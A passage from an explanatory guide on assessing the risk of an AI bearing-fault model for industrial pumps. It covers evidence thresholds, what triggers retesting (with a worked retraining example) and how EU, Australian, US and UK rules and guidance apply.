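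It is better to end the period when there is enough evidence. According to the event tree, the model can replace the rounds without increasing the risk only if it misses fewer than 30% of defects. Catching nine out of nine independent defects would show this at 95% confidence. The plant would wait about 90 years for nine defects of its own, but a supplier that monitors 1,000 similar pumps might see that many in a month or so. The supplier's customers would have to keep inspecting pumps that the model scores as healthy, or nobody would learn of the misses in time to count them properly.

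The company should refuse to deploy the AI if the possible harm is severe and it can neither get the evidence it needs nor add a safeguard that works without the AI. It should also reject the proposal to defer maintenance on the standby pump, because that would increase the risk even if the model were perfect. When it refuses, the company should record what would change its decision and remember that the existing risk remains.

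### Changes that reopen the assessment

An approval applies to one version of the model in one plant, operated in a particular way. When any of these changes, the owner of the register has to decide which evidence still holds.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or a new version of the model | Any of the model's answers may be different | All tests of the model, compared fault by fault |
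| An update to the surrounding software | The same readings may reach the model as different numbers | A replay of fixed records, then the full tests if any score changes |
| New sensors or conversions | The test records came from the old instruments | The sensor check, the injected faults, and model tests on recordings from the new sensors |
| A different pump speed, bearing or grease | Wear may look different or grow faster | The tests of the operating range and the timing of warnings |
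| Cancelled rounds, fewer staff or longer test intervals | The safeguards may be slower or less reliable | The safeguard tests and the event tree |
| A missed failure or security breach elsewhere | The team may have overlooked the cause | The hazard analysis for that cause |

Retraining needs the widest retesting because it adjusts all of a model's internal numbers together. Suppose a simple bearing model measures the strength and roughness of the vibration, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It warns the planner when the total reaches 6. Both weights start at 1.0, and the model misses a bearing with grease damage. The developers add examples of grease damage to the training data and retrain the model, which changes the weights to 0.8 for strength and 1.3 for roughness.

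| Bearing | Strength | Roughness | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grease damage | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.50 (missed) | 6.15 (warning) |
| Ring damage | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.50 (warning) | 5.95 (missed) |
| Healthy but noisy | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.30 (no warning) | 6.14 (false alarm) |

With the new weights, the model detects the grease damage but now misses the ring damage and raises a false alarm. A tester who checked only the grease damage would approve the change. It may sometimes be better to leave the model unchanged and add a separate conventional rule for grease, because testers would then need to repeat only the tests that the rule could affect.

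Adelard advises that, while developing a system, companies consider the burden of retesting it, since keeping the justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that rarely change. If a full retest takes three weeks and the supplier issues an update every month, a plant would spend 36 weeks a year testing. Its contract should therefore allow it to postpone or refuse updates.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

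**European Union.** The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but many of its duties take effect later. Article 9 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the supplier, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics chosen in advance and continue this risk management throughout the system's life. A plant that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

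The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without amending Article 9. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for checking compliance.

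According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The bearing model might therefore be high-risk at a power station but fall outside this category at a chemical works.

The amended definition of a safety component covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the provision with this exclusion applies only from 2 August 2028. That is eight months after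 the duties for critical infrastructure begin.

Draft guidelines from the European Commission give an example close to the bearing model. The Commission would not treat predictive maintenance as a safety component if it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can operate safely without it. A plant that cancels its monthly rounds therefore weakens its case for exemption. The Commission would treat an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component. Keeping a person in charge of the decision does not exempt a system, because the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission looks at the system's intended purpose and not at human involvement.

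The draft is older than the amended definition. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Assessors should look for that version before they rely on these examples, though even the final guidelines will only interpret the law.

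A plant can also become the provider, for example by changing a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original supplier must then tell the plant about known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The plant should look for such a clause before signing the contract.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires a risk management programme that covers cyber, information-security and supply-chain risks, but does not prescribe a method for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), describes AI-specific frameworks as only "strongly encouraged". Companies must report cyber incidents with a relevant or significant impact, including those that involve AI. CISC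 also advises them to avoid relying on AI output for critical systems, which would be hard for a plant that had replaced its monthly rounds with the bearing model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, although some areas might need clarification. Its overview of this work, last updated in November 2026, lists no AI-specific rule. A US nuclear plant therefore has to meet the existing requirements for whatever equipment or activity the AI affects. The NRC now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, which matters to anyone searching its website.

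The ALARP duty applies to British nuclear companies whether or not they use AI. For computer-based systems, they are expected to show that the developers worked to a high standard and that an independent assessment found the system fit for purpose. Adelard expects AI to meet both requirements but thinks both will be difficult to meet. Good practice in AI development is not yet settled, and independent assessors can often do little more than test the trained model from the outside. Adelard's report is a contractor's advice to ONR, not ONR policy. The joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators and the December 2025 security guidance from CISA and its partners are also only advice.

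### Whether the file becomes paperwork

Critics often say that people write risk files to get approval and never read them again. By the time the assessor starts work, the company may have already paid for the AI, and everyone involved wants to deploy it. Copying rows from an earlier project is also easier than spending a week testing a safeguard. The failure analysis for the helicopter that crashed in 2016, for example, included unworkable emergency procedures. EU legislators have also accepted that complying with the AI Act was a heavier burden than they expected, and now allow smaller companies to submit simplified technical documentation.

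These are good reasons to keep the file short, but missing records can also be dangerous, as with the unlogged gauge faults at Buncefield and the confusion over a metal particle before the 2009 helicopter crash. A register with a named owner might not have changed either outcome, but it would have given somebody a reason to ask about the faults or the particle.

The company can check whether staff follow the register in practice. Every few months, somebody who did not write it could pick five rows at random, go to the pumps and ask a technician to demonstrate the safeguards. If the technician has never heard of the sensor check, that row is wrong, and its owner should stop the use of the scores until somebody has fixed the problem. The company can also ask which decisions the register has changed. If it has never led anyone to narrow a task, delay an update or refuse a proposal, either the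 company's projects had unusually few problems or it made its decisions before anyone filled in the rows.
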